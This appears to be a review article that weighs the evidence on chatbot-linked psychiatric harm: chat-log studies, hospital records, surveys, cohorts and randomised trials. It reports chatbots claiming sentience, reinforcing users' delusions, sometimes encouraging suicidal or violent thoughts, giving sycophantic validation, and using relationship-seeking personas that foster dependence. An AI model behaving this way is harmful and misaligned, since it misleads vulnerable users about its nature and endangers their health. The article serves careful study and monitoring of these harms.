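To check Gemini's labels, the team took ten messages that Gemini had flagged and ten random messages for each code, 560 in total. Three researchers judged each message without seeing Gemini's label. The kappa between Gemini's labels and the majority judgment was 0.566, close to the 0.613 among the researchers.

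The 280 random messages are a better guide to the rates, and the results there are less reassuring. The researchers found the relevant code in 25 of them, and Gemini found it in 49. If the whole collection followed the same pattern, Gemini's rates would be about twice what the researchers would have reported. The numbers are small, though, and the error differs between codes. For the code about the chatbot misrepresenting its abilities, agreement was close to chance, at 0.08.

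Gemini labelled 15.5% of users' messages as delusional and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as claiming or implying sentience. It also labelled at least one message from every participant as treating the chatbot as sentient, but in a log of thousands of messages, one mislabelled message is enough to count a participant. The researchers also summarised each log as a whole and listed AI sentience as a theme in nine of the 19, which is probably the more useful figure.

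The team checked the most serious messages more carefully. Two researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged for a user's suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of 81 suicide flags and 82 of 133 violence flags. This check could not find messages that Gemini had missed.

| After the user expressed | Chatbot discouraged it | Chatbot encouraged or facilitated it |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 56.4% | 9.9% |
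| Violent thoughts | 16.7% | 33.3% |

(One passage in the paper gives 17% for encouraging violence, apparently a mix-up of the last two figures.) One participant, who believed OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AI, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

### Do romance and claims of sentience prolong conversations?

Moore, Mehta and colleagues also tested whether some kinds of message were associated with longer conversations. They predicted how many more messages would follow each one, adjusting for how far into the conversation it came. After the user or the chatbot sent a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also lasted substantially longer when the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

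It is tempting to conclude that a chatbot keeps people talking by declaring its love. The analysis can't show this, partly because of the adjustment for position:

messages remaining = total length × (1 − share of the conversation already over)

If two messages are at the same relative position in their conversations, the one with more messages still to come is in the longer conversation. For example, a message halfway through a 1,000-message conversation has 500 still to come, while one halfway through a 20-message conversation has 10. The result therefore means that romantic messages tend to occur in long conversations, which would also be true if people only turned romantic after hours of talking. The paper acknowledges that such topics could either promote long conversations or result from them.

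Loneliness could also confound the link, if lonely users both talk for longer and are more inclined to romance.

The study also has no comparison group. Contented users of companion apps may well exchange romantic messages in long conversations too. If they do so just as often, romance may explain why people keep chatting but not why these 19 came to harm. Similarly, the 21.2% rate for sentience would be a warning sign if the rate were 2% among equally heavy users who stayed well, but of little use if it were 20%. Logs from such users, matched for hours of use and labelled the same way, would help settle this. Showing that the chatbot's words made people keep chatting would require an experiment that varied what it said.

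### Who influences whom

Researchers can also look for the chatbot's influence in the order of messages in a log. *The Dynamics of Delusion*, by Mehta and colleagues, uses 390,447 messages from 19 people, recruited through the same support group and media contacts. Its model of two-way influence supports the idea of a feedback loop and estimates how strong each influence is and how long it lasts.

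In the model, every delusional message leaves a trace that makes later delusional messages more likely and then fades. For each new message:

log-odds of delusion = speaker's baseline + trace of the other side's delusional messages + trace of the speaker's own

Each trace has its own strength and its own half-life, which is the number of turns it takes to lose half its effect. Traces add up, so several delusional messages in quick succession can have a large influence.

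| Influence | Strength | Half-life, in turns | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message has a very strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but the effect soon disappears. The chatbot's effect on the user is weaker and lasts longer, though less than a tenth of it remains after three turns. The largest accumulated effect is that of the chatbot's messages on its own later ones. It averages 1.09 on the log-odds scale, which roughly triples the odds that the chatbot's next message will be delusional.

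This makes sense because each reply draws on the conversation so far, including the chatbot's earlier mistakes. It also fits DelusionEval, where a longer history led to more delusional replies. Mehta and colleagues conclude that safety tests should check both whether a chatbot avoids bad replies and whether it can recover after one. They also recommend building tests from real conversations, as DelusionEval does.

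The study relies on Granger causality. One series "Granger-causes" another if its past improves predictions of the other beyond what the other's own past provides. A falling barometer passes this test for storms but doesn't cause them. In the logs, a worsening illness or a persistent topic could be the underlying cause, as the weather is for the barometer and the storm. If a user and a chatbot spend an evening on a theory of cosmic consciousness, both will send delusional messages for as long as the topic lasts, and this may appear in the results as the chatbot influencing itself.

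Errors in the labels are another problem. The labelling model missed about a fifth of the users' delusional messages, and a third of the user messages it flagged were not delusional. If it misses a user's delusional message but flags the chatbot's enthusiastic reply, the user's next delusional message will seem to result from that reply, even though the user already held the belief. The labelling model's input also included the three preceding messages, so a delusional reply from the chatbot might have made it more likely to flag the user's next message. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats the labels as free of error. Running their model again on a sample labelled by people would show how much these errors affect the results.

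The model covers only messages that endorse delusions, so it can't estimate whether a chatbot that disagrees would help. It also measures what people wrote, and someone can stop writing about a belief without giving it up.

### Cases that reach the press

News stories brought this subject to public attention, and they are the most heavily selected kind of evidence. For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) searched Google News and analysed 71 articles published between September 2025 and January 2026, which covered 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with a clear outcome, 35 reported a death by suicide and 12 a psychiatric hospitalisation.

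These figures count articles, not people, so a suicide that ten outlets cover counts ten times. They also reflect what makes news. Of the 45 articles for which the team recorded whether legal action was mentioned, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. A lawsuit gives journalists a named family, a sequence of events and often the chat transcripts, but few people sue over milder harms such as a month of lost sleep. Chung and colleagues suggest that the best-known cases may therefore be those that reached the courts or regulators.

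Suicide deaths feature in 2% of the accounts sent to the Human Line Project, compared with 57% of the articles with a clear outcome. Minors feature in 7% of the accounts and 30% of the articles. Neither set shows how common suicide is among people harmed by chatbots, because families in court may not fill in a support group's form and newspapers rarely cover people who recover.

The articles also often lack details that a psychiatrist would want. Of the 61 articles for which the team recorded the main evidence, 34 relied on chat logs or screenshots and only one on a police or medical report. More than half of the 71 articles gave no information about the person's earlier mental health, and only four mentioned any alternative explanation, such as drug use or an earlier illness. A press report that someone had no psychiatric history may mean only that nobody found one. Pierre and colleagues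 list what a careful interview might uncover, including undiagnosed mood disorders, a family history of psychosis, and the use of cannabis or even caffeine.

The collections also overlap. The Human Line Project supplied both the 185 accounts and some of the 19 logs, and several people who donated logs had already appeared in the news. If a belief in conscious AI appears in all of these sources, that may be partly because some of the same people are in more than one of them.

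Recruiting people differently would remove some of this selection. In January 2026, the University of California, San Francisco, announced a study with Stanford that would compare psychiatric patients' chat logs with their histories and treatment records (UCSF, 2026). Those patients would enter the study because they were ill, whether or not they blamed a chatbot. They would still have to agree to share their logs, and those with something to hide from their doctors might refuse.

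## Health records and population surveys

Psychiatric services know how many patients they have treated, and survey teams know how many people responded, so both can calculate the share of people who have a problem. This is not possible with cases that reach support groups or newspapers, because the number of people who could have had the problem is unknown. Health records and surveys also include people who use chatbots and stay well.

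### The Danish records study

Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026), in *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, searched the psychiatric records of the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. They worked in five steps:

1. Fix the population. Between September 2022, three months before the launch of ChatGPT, and June 2025, 53,974 patients had at least one contact with the region's psychiatric services.
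2. Search the notes. Staff had written 10.7 million notes on these patients. The team looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten likely misspellings of each, which ChatGPT itself had suggested.
3. Collect the matches. At least one of the 22 terms appeared in 181 notes on 126 patients.
4. Judge them. Two of the researchers separately read the notes and decided whether chatbot use might have added to the patient's symptoms, for example by feeding a delusion or answering questions about suicide methods. They discussed any disagreements until they reached a consensus.
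5. Sort the cases. They found 38 patients with possible harm and grouped them by main symptom.

Eleven of the 38 had delusions, six had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves, and five had an eating disorder. The other 16 had problems such as mania, compulsions, depression or anxiety. The team withheld exact numbers for these smaller groups so that nobody could identify a patient.

The notes also describe 32 patients whose chatbot use seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness, and 20 who used chatbots for practical tasks. Staff have more reason to record a problem than a benefit, so these counts don't show that harm and benefit are about equally common.

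Østergaard says in Aarhus University's *New research* that chatbot use is risky for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and urges caution. The precaution is sensible, but the notes can't show how these patients would have fared without a chatbot. The criteria also included delusions about a chatbot, and in some of those cases the chatbot may have been only the subject of the delusion.

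### Why 38 patients is a floor

The 38 patients make up 0.07% of the total. Patients were counted only if they had a problem with a chatbot and told a member of staff, who recorded it using one of the 22 terms. The search would have missed a note that mentioned only "Gemini", "Replika" or "AI". Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, and patients may not raise the subject themselves. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, some patients disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they have told it.

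Asking patients directly can reveal much more chatbot use than their clinical notes record. In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026), 30.1% of 812 psychotherapy outpatients in Essen, Germany, said they had consulted an AI chatbot about mental health. In the Danish data, only 0.23% of patients had notes that mentioned a chatbot. Part of this gap reflects a real difference in use, since the Danish data start before ChatGPT existed and the German data start in October 2025. But even if only 5% of the Danish patients, or about 2,700 people, had consulted a chatbot about their mental health, fewer than one in 20 of them would have a chatbot mentioned in their notes.

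The count of 38 is a minimum only for patients with possible harm, because some of them might have become just as ill without a chatbot. Chatbots probably harmed more than 38 patients, because the notes must miss many cases, but the study didn't measure that number.

The rise in the number of notes mentioning chatbots over the period is even harder to interpret. Suppose chatbots harm 100 of the region's patients every year, and staff write down 2% of these cases in 2023 and 10% in 2025. Recorded cases would rise from two to ten, even though the number of patients harmed had stayed the same. Østergaard thinks growing awareness among staff explains part of the actual rise, and growth in chatbot use would add to it.

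Comparing health records that link chatbots to harm with those that mention chatbots without harm would help a little in explaining a rise in the first group. If both rise at the same rate, staff may just be writing about chatbots more often. If records of harm rise faster, chatbots may be doing more harm, or staff may have learned to look for "AI psychosis" from news stories.

Awareness is likely to keep growing. Vernmark and Andersson (2026), in *Generative AI Adoption Among Swedish Psychologists and Psychology Master’s Students*, found that 442 of 990 respondents had patients or clients who used generative AI for mental health. A search of records from 2026 would therefore probably find more cases than the Danish one did, even if the rate of harm had stayed the same.

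### A misleading match with OpenAI's figure

The Danish 0.07% happens to equal OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the two figures measure different things. OpenAI's figure covers users in a single week, whether or not their symptoms are related to ChatGPT. The Danish figure is a share of psychiatric patients over almost three years, including those who did not use a chatbot, and it counts any symptom that a chatbot might have worsened. For delusions alone, the Danish share is 0.02%.

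*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a Vanderbilt study, identified 28 patients with psychosis that chatbot use had worsened, or 0.013% of the 215,712 patients who received mental health care. The researchers write that this "converges with" OpenAI's figures of 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. But OpenAI's figure for users is about five times as high as the study's figure for patients, and its other figure counts messages rather than people, so the study can't confirm it.

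Comparing the two hospital studies with each other makes more sense. Their rates for delusions and psychosis, 0.02% and 0.013%, are fairly close, but both depend on what staff wrote down. The rates could be close because the hospitals miss a similar share of cases.

The Vanderbilt team separated some cases that the Danish criteria combine. Of 73 patients with a psychotic disorder and a relevant mention of AI, 28 had symptoms that chatbot use had worsened, 17 had used AI harmlessly (to find recipes, for example), and 28 had delusions involving AI but no documented chatbot use. In the first group, the researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients and set off new symptoms in only three previously healthy patients.

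Seventeen of the 28 patients in that group were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 whose use was harmless. The researchers suggest that people in the early phase of psychosis may be particularly vulnerable. Alternatively, clinicians may search hardest for a trigger when someone first becomes psychotic, and so be more likely to ask about chatbots and blame them. Asking every patient the same questions at every episode would help separate these explanations.

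### Asking people directly

Surveys also reach people who have never seen a psychiatrist. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 20,847 adults who opted in to an online survey in April and May 2025. The team weighted the answers to match the national population. Participants reported how often they used AI, from "never" to "multiple times a day", and completed the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27.

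About 10% of participants used AI at least daily. Of these, 32.0% reached the usual threshold of 10, compared with 25.9% of other participants. After adjustment for age, gender, education, income, race and type of area, people who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than those who never used it, and people who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher.

The difference is small, and people who used AI more than once a day did not have higher depression scores than those who used it once a day. Only personal use was linked to higher scores, not use for work or school. The survey also found no link among people aged 18 to 24, but it had only 214 daily users of that age and could easily have missed one.

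Perlis and colleagues say that their results fit equally well with AI use causing depression, depression leading to AI use, or neither. Reverse causation is easy to imagine, since someone who can't sleep and has stopped seeing friends may well open a chatbot at three in the morning. Confounding could also produce the whole gap. Suppose that 30% of adults are lonely and that AI has no effect on anyone's mood:

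| | Lonely adults | Other adults |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all adults | 30% | 70% |
| Use AI daily | 20% | 8% |
| Score 10 or more on the PHQ-9 | 45% | 18% |

With these invented figures, 32% of daily users would score 10 or more, compared with 25% of everyone else. This gap is almost as large as the one in the survey, and it arises only because a larger share of daily users are lonely. The team adjusted for demographics and social media use, but not for loneliness or earlier psychiatric diagnoses.

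Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* on the medical news site Healio, reported on an Israeli survey in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support or other help with mental health. Blizovsky (2026), in the Hebrew-language magazine *Hayadan*, reported that 29.3% of the 584 AI users surveyed had sought such support at least once, and that the share was 47% among those in severe distress. The higher share is consistent with distress leading people to chatbots. Because people in distress look for help, it would appear even if chatbots did them no harm, or did them good. Both figures are shares of AI users, so they can't be applied to all adults.

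The German clinic study comes closer to measuring harm. Between October 2025 and March 2026, patients on their first visit answered questions about chatbots as part of the routine intake questionnaire. They had come for psychotherapy, not to report a bad experience with a chatbot, so the study avoids the selection in a support group's form. Of the 197 chatbot users who answered a question about crises, 121 had used a chatbot in a personal crisis, and 82 of those said it had not helped.

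The possible answers were "no", "yes and helpful" and "yes but not helpful", so patients could not distinguish a chatbot that failed to help from one that made things worse. People whose crisis a chatbot resolved also have less reason to seek psychotherapy, so the clinic sees few of them. The share who found chatbots unhelpful may therefore be lower among people in crisis generally than among the clinic's patients.

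Another 236 patients skipped the main question about chatbot use. Diel, Weber and colleagues used these patients' age, sex and diagnoses to predict that 29.5% of them had used a chatbot for mental health, close to the rate among those who answered. This suggests that differences in those three characteristics did not bias the result much, but some patients may still have skipped the question because they were embarrassed about their use.

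### Following the same people

Measuring the same people more than once helps with both problems. If heavy use in January predicts a rise in depression by June, the rise can't have caused the heavy use. Comparing people with their own earlier scores also removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as a shy temperament, but not of things that change, such as a divorce in March that leads someone both to become depressed and to confide in a chatbot.

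*Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026), by a US team, used target trial emulation, in which researchers describe the randomised trial they would have liked to run and then imitate it as closely as they can with observational data. The treatment was using AI several times a week or more. Of 19,099 adults who took part between June 2024 and January 2025, 3,109 returned for follow-up. After weighting, frequent users' depression scores had changed by 0.18 points less than other people's, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.94 to 0.59.

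That makes it unlikely that frequent use raises depression by a whole point on average over a few months. The team concludes that AI use is unlikely to increase depression in most US adults. This seems reasonable to me, but 84% of participants did not return, and weighting can't fully correct for this if people who became depressed stopped answering. Many frequent users had also probably started before the first survey, so their starting scores would already include any earlier harm.

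The result does little to rule out rare, severe harm. If frequent use raised the scores of 1 in 100 users by ten points and left the rest unchanged, the average would rise by only 0.1 points, well inside the confidence interval. The team looked for groups that responded differently and found none, but the follow-up included fewer than 500 frequent users if they returned at the same rate as everyone else.

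Studies of people who use chatbots for company give less reassuring results. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people took part at least once and 979 completed all four surveys. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who used chatbots more for social purposes tended to feel more isolated four months later.

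However, the second link appeared only when Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question. With a broader measure of social connection, they found only the first link, that feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use. The broader measure changes slowly, so it may have missed a small effect over four months, or the single question may have picked up passing moods. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

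In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. They conclude that sustained use predicts lower well-being, mainly because heavy users spend less time with other people. But after they accounted for well-being in the first survey and use in the second, early use had no significant direct link to later well-being. The negative link was indirect, through later use, which they measured in the same survey as later well-being and time spent with people. Like a one-off survey, this part of the study can't establish which came first, because people whose well-being fell during the year might have withdrawn from others and turned to the chatbot. The indirect effect was also tiny, about 0.03 standard deviations.

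Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a before-and-after study of Replika, a companion app, that used public Reddit posts instead of questionnaires. Researchers compared the posts of nearly 2,000 users from the year before they first mentioned a companion with those from the year after, and matched the users with similar people. Users' posts showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts over time. Matching helps account for lasting differences between people, but some users may have downloaded Replika because their lives had just got worse. Users may also have become more willing to write about their distress.

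These results don't necessarily conflict with the US study, because that team counted every kind of AI use, including help with spreadsheets. Future cohort studies should separate uses by purpose. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* did this in a six-month study of 3,533 Japanese adults, with purposes including conversation, advice, programming and translation. There is even less evidence on teenagers. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes long-term studies of them as "especially limited".

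### What a monitoring system would need

Cohorts of a few thousand people will contain hardly any cases of psychosis, so counting rare harms requires data from whole health services. Morrin and colleagues propose a system in which clinicians would file a brief report on each suspected episode and patients could agree to donate their chat logs. Researchers would ideally link the reports and logs to later events in health records, such as admissions, changes of medication and self-harm.

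Morrin and colleagues hope to move the debate "from anecdotes to denominators and effect sizes". Reports of suspected episodes can't provide denominators or effect sizes by themselves, because they leave out users who stay well. Clinics would also have to ask every patient about chatbots, including those who seem to have no trouble with them.

The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* suggests asking patients which models they use, for what, how often, and how this affects their work and relationships. Olisaeloka and colleagues also suggest asking how much patients trust the chatbot and treat it as a person, and whether heavy use coincides with insomnia, intoxication or stress. The German study shows that a clinic can include a few such questions in its intake questionnaire, although more than a fifth of patients skipped the main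 question.

The record should also include the model version. The name "ChatGPT" doesn't identify the model, because OpenAI has changed the models behind it many times. The Vanderbilt team could relate cases to GPT-4o only by date, and a patient seen after its release may have used a different model. Patients often won't know the version, but researchers could find it by comparing a donated log that includes dates with the company's own records.

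Linking chat logs to health records would create an extremely sensitive dataset. Morrin and colleagues recommend using as little data as possible, storing names separately and giving researchers access only in secure environments. Chat logs are harder to anonymise than blood tests because people tell chatbots about their relatives, employers and home towns. The study that UCSF and Stanford announced would try this linkage on a small scale.

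Reporting of drug side effects is an obvious model. In Britain, for example, both doctors and patients can report a suspected side effect through the Yellow Card scheme, without having to prove that the drug caused it. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* calls for a similar public register for chatbots, open to health professionals, users and families. Much of a drug report has an equivalent:

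| Useful in a drug report | Equivalent for a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Drug, dose and batch | Product, model version, memory settings, hours of use |
| Dates of first dose and first symptoms | Dates of first heavy use and first symptoms |
| Other drugs and illnesses | Drugs, sleep loss, stress and earlier illness |
| Whether symptoms eased after stopping | Whether symptoms eased after stopping, and what else changed |
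| Outcome | Recovery, hospital admission, self-harm or death |

Drug regulators can look for warning signs even without knowing how many people take a drug. They compare the mix of problems in the reports:

reporting ratio = share of this product's reports that mention a problem / share of other products' reports that mention it

Suppose a register holds 200 reports about one chatbot, 60 of which mention delusions, and 300 reports about all other chatbots, 30 of which mention them. Delusions then appear in 30% of reports about the first chatbot and 10% of reports about the others, a ratio of 3, which makes the first chatbot worth investigating further. The ratio can't establish how common delusions are among users or whether the chatbot caused them. News stories about delusions and that chatbot could also raise the ratio by prompting people to report such cases.

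Chatbots would be harder to monitor than drugs in some ways. Prescription records show roughly who took a drug and how much, but only the companies know who uses a chatbot and for how long. A tablet also has the same contents for everyone, while two users of the same model can have completely different conversations.

There doesn't yet seem to be a clinical register of chatbot harms. In October 2025, an article in Psychiatric Times reported no known systematic monitoring of these harms, and Chung and colleagues have since called for structured surveillance. Two general registers of AI incidents exist, but they rely heavily on news stories. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions and files press reports, including Futurism's *Doctors Say AI Use Is Almost Certainly Linked to Developing Psychosis* (2025), which is based on a Wall Street Journal story.

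The other register is the OECD's incident monitor, whose entries don't represent the organisation's official views. Its AI-generated entry *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) lists the Danish records study as an incident on the grounds that chatbot use "directly led to" worsening mental health and even suicides. However, Olsen and colleagues say that their notes are not evidence of cause.

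## Experiments that test whether chatbots cause harm

A randomised trial can estimate how a group of users would have fared without a chatbot, although nobody can observe this for a particular user. If a coin toss decides who uses a chatbot, the two groups will on average start out equally lonely, ill and short of sleep, and will also match on things nobody measured. If they later differ by more than chance would explain, the assignment caused the difference.

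A randomised experiment can show the effects only of what was randomised, which could be access to a chatbot, a feature such as voice, the style of the replies or the topic of conversation. A trial that compares voice with text can show that one is worse than the other, but not that either is worse than no chatbot.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report the trial that accompanied OpenAI's analysis of ChatGPT logs. Participants received a ChatGPT account and agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The team crossed three versions of ChatGPT with three kinds of conversation, which made nine groups of about 109 people:

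- The version was text only, a voice with an engaging personality, or a voice with a more distant and professional one.
- The conversation started from a personal prompt each day (such as "Help me reflect on my most treasured memory"), from a practical one about something like budgeting, or from whatever the participant liked.

Questionnaires measured loneliness (averaged on a scale from 1 to 4), contact with other people (0 to 5), emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) and problematic use. Phang and colleagues note that the team took the starting scores for dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so the reported changes exclude any that happened during that week.

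By the end of the trial, participants were on average less lonely but socialised less. Everyone had used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change.

The published accounts differ on whether the assigned conditions had any effect. Phang and colleagues reported that, after adjusting for time spent using the chatbot, people assigned to either voice were less lonely, less dependent and had less problematic use than people assigned to text. People assigned personal conversations were lonelier than those assigned open-ended ones, but were less dependent and had less problematic use. A later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effect of any condition.

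The later result is safer to rely on, because adjusting for time spent can undo the randomisation. The assigned condition affected how long people talked, and the engaging voice with no set topic was the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users. Suppose voice has no effect on loneliness but is more fun than text, so that an ordinary person talks to the chatbot for 30 minutes a day, while only unusually lonely people type for that long. Comparing voice and text users who spend 30 minutes a day would then compare ordinary people with lonely ones, and voice would seem to protect against loneliness.

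A finding of "no significant effect" does not rule out a small effect. With about 327 people for each version of ChatGPT, a simple comparison of two versions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small. It would probably miss a much smaller difference.

Dropout is a bigger worry, since only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished the study. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but if people who found the engaging voice upsetting were more likely to quit, the results from those who stayed would make that voice look better than it was.

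### Why the link with heavy use is a correlation

The trial finding that attracted the most attention was that the heaviest users' contact with other people fell significantly and their emotional dependence rose significantly. The later version of the paper reports that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, regardless of their assigned condition.

The team randomised features and topics, but participants chose how long to use the chatbot. The comparison by usage time is therefore observational and has the same problems as the surveys. Adjusting for participants' loneliness at the start doesn't account for later events, such as a break-up in the second week, that could affect both their usage and their loneliness.

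A trial could test the effect of time spent using a chatbot by assigning some people to five minutes a day and others to an hour. Researchers would have to keep people to their assigned time, which is hard because participants can easily use another chatbot.

### Sycophantic replies and the willingness to apologise

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, randomised how a chatbot responded to a personal conflict. In two experiments, a total of 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives, over eight rounds of live chat, with a model set up to be sycophantic or not.

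Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the effect of the sycophantic replies compared with the critical ones.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone of reply also varied | Imagined dispute, supposed author also varied | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
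| Willingness to come back with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The live chat is the most realistic of the three and has the smallest effects, so its figures are probably the best guide to ordinary use. Even there, the 95% confidence interval for willingness to repair is well below zero (−0.75 to −0.22). In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

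Neither a warm tone nor a claim that a human had written the reply significantly changed how far it swayed participants' judgement of the quarrel. Participants trusted the reply less when told that an AI had written it but were swayed just as much, which suggests that an "AI-generated" label may not protect users.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read "neutral" replies as agreement, so the gap of 1.03 points does not show how much harm the sycophantic model did. That model may have made people more sure of themselves, the critical model may have made them less sure, or both. In the live chat, nobody knew who had been in the wrong. The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that the team deliberately asked for ambiguous and fairly low-stakes conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing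 to apologise for.

The "dependence" in the title is also milder than emotional dependence. Participants said they would return to the chatbot with similar questions, but they did not say it had displaced anyone in their lives.

The experiments establish one step of the feedback loop that Dohnány and colleagues proposed, which is that a single agreeable conversation makes people more certain of what they already thought. The trial doesn't test whether a second conversation adds to the effect of the first, or whether the effect is the same for a belief about government spies as for a belief about a quarrel with a flatmate.

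### Chatbots built to seek a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed people for a month and varied the chatbot's personality. They used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. Adding the vector made Meta's Llama 3.1 70B act warmer and more invested in the user and talk more about its supposed feelings, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The team made five versions, from −1 (most distant) to +1 (most relationship-seeking), much as a drug trial uses several doses.

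In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment also determined whether they discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the chatbot could draw on their earlier conversations. About 89% finished, a far higher share than in the MIT and OpenAI trial.

People who used a relationship-seeking version of the chatbot scored higher on several measures of attachment than people who used a distant one. On scales from 0 to 100, they were 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended, felt 10.3 points better understood, and were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. Attachment was strongest at the moderate setting of +0.5, and the warmest version put some people off.

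Participants' health didn't change detectably. On a combined score for depression, anxiety and well-being, the difference was 0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. For loneliness and social connection, it was 0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10. These intervals are narrow enough to show that a month of short chats with a warm model instead of a cold one has very little effect, on average, on people's health.

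Kirk and colleagues see a warning in how the ratings moved over the month. At the first session, relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging than distant ones, and by the twentieth the lead had shrunk to 4. Meanwhile, people became sadder about conversations ending. Addiction researchers distinguish "liking" something from "wanting" it, and wanting a thing more while liking it less is a pattern they associate with dependence. The team found it in 23% of participants, and turned the difference between versions into a number needed to harm:

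number needed to harm = 1 / (rate with the exposure − rate without it)

For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, one more person showed the pattern. The rate rose by about 4.3 percentage points, from roughly 21% to 25%. When the chatbot was both relationship-seeking and used for personal conversations, there was one more case for every 11 people.

The term "harm" may overstate this finding. The team sorted participants into four profiles by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. If ratings had drifted at random, about a quarter of participants would have landed in each profile, so the 23% is unremarkable by itself. The difference between versions is better evidence because participants were assigned to them at random, but it shows only that more people had a pattern that might precede dependence, and people could fit that pattern without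 neglecting friends or duties.

People who discussed personal matters with a chatbot for a month had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. This difference may reflect a benefit from the political conversations rather than harm from the personal ones. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single conversation and were assessed a month later. Compared with them, people who had discussed politics all month were in better emotional health, and people who had discussed personal matters were about the same. This comparison is weaker than the others because the team didn't assign people to the two studies at random.

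### Giving people a chatbot, or taking it away

Unlike these trials, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included a group without a chatbot. The study assigned 183 people either to talk to a companion chatbot every day for 21 days or to play word games, and found no significant effect on social health or relationships. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison could easily miss an effect smaller than 0.4 standard deviations.

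SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a similar experiment led by Ruo-Ning Li at the University of British Columbia. Nearly 300 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, talking to a chatbot designed to be as supportive as possible, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal, but this doesn't show that it caused harm. It would do harm if lonely students turned to it instead of to each other, but the experiment didn't test this because students couldn't choose between the two.

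Trials that give people a chatbot have trouble finding participants who don't already use one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead had existing users stop. They assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Software blocked more than 30 assistants. The control group gave up AI for a day so that both groups would have some experience of abstaining and would be about equally likely to stay in the study.

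Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group (p = 0.028, which implies a confidence interval from about −0.19 to −0.01). That group also reported more social support and met more people in person. Their mood, general well-being and working hours didn't change significantly.

The effect is small and only just distinguishable from zero. It is still interesting because 84.4% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, not for company. Some said that without it they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help, so using an assistant for practical questions may remove a reason to talk to other people.

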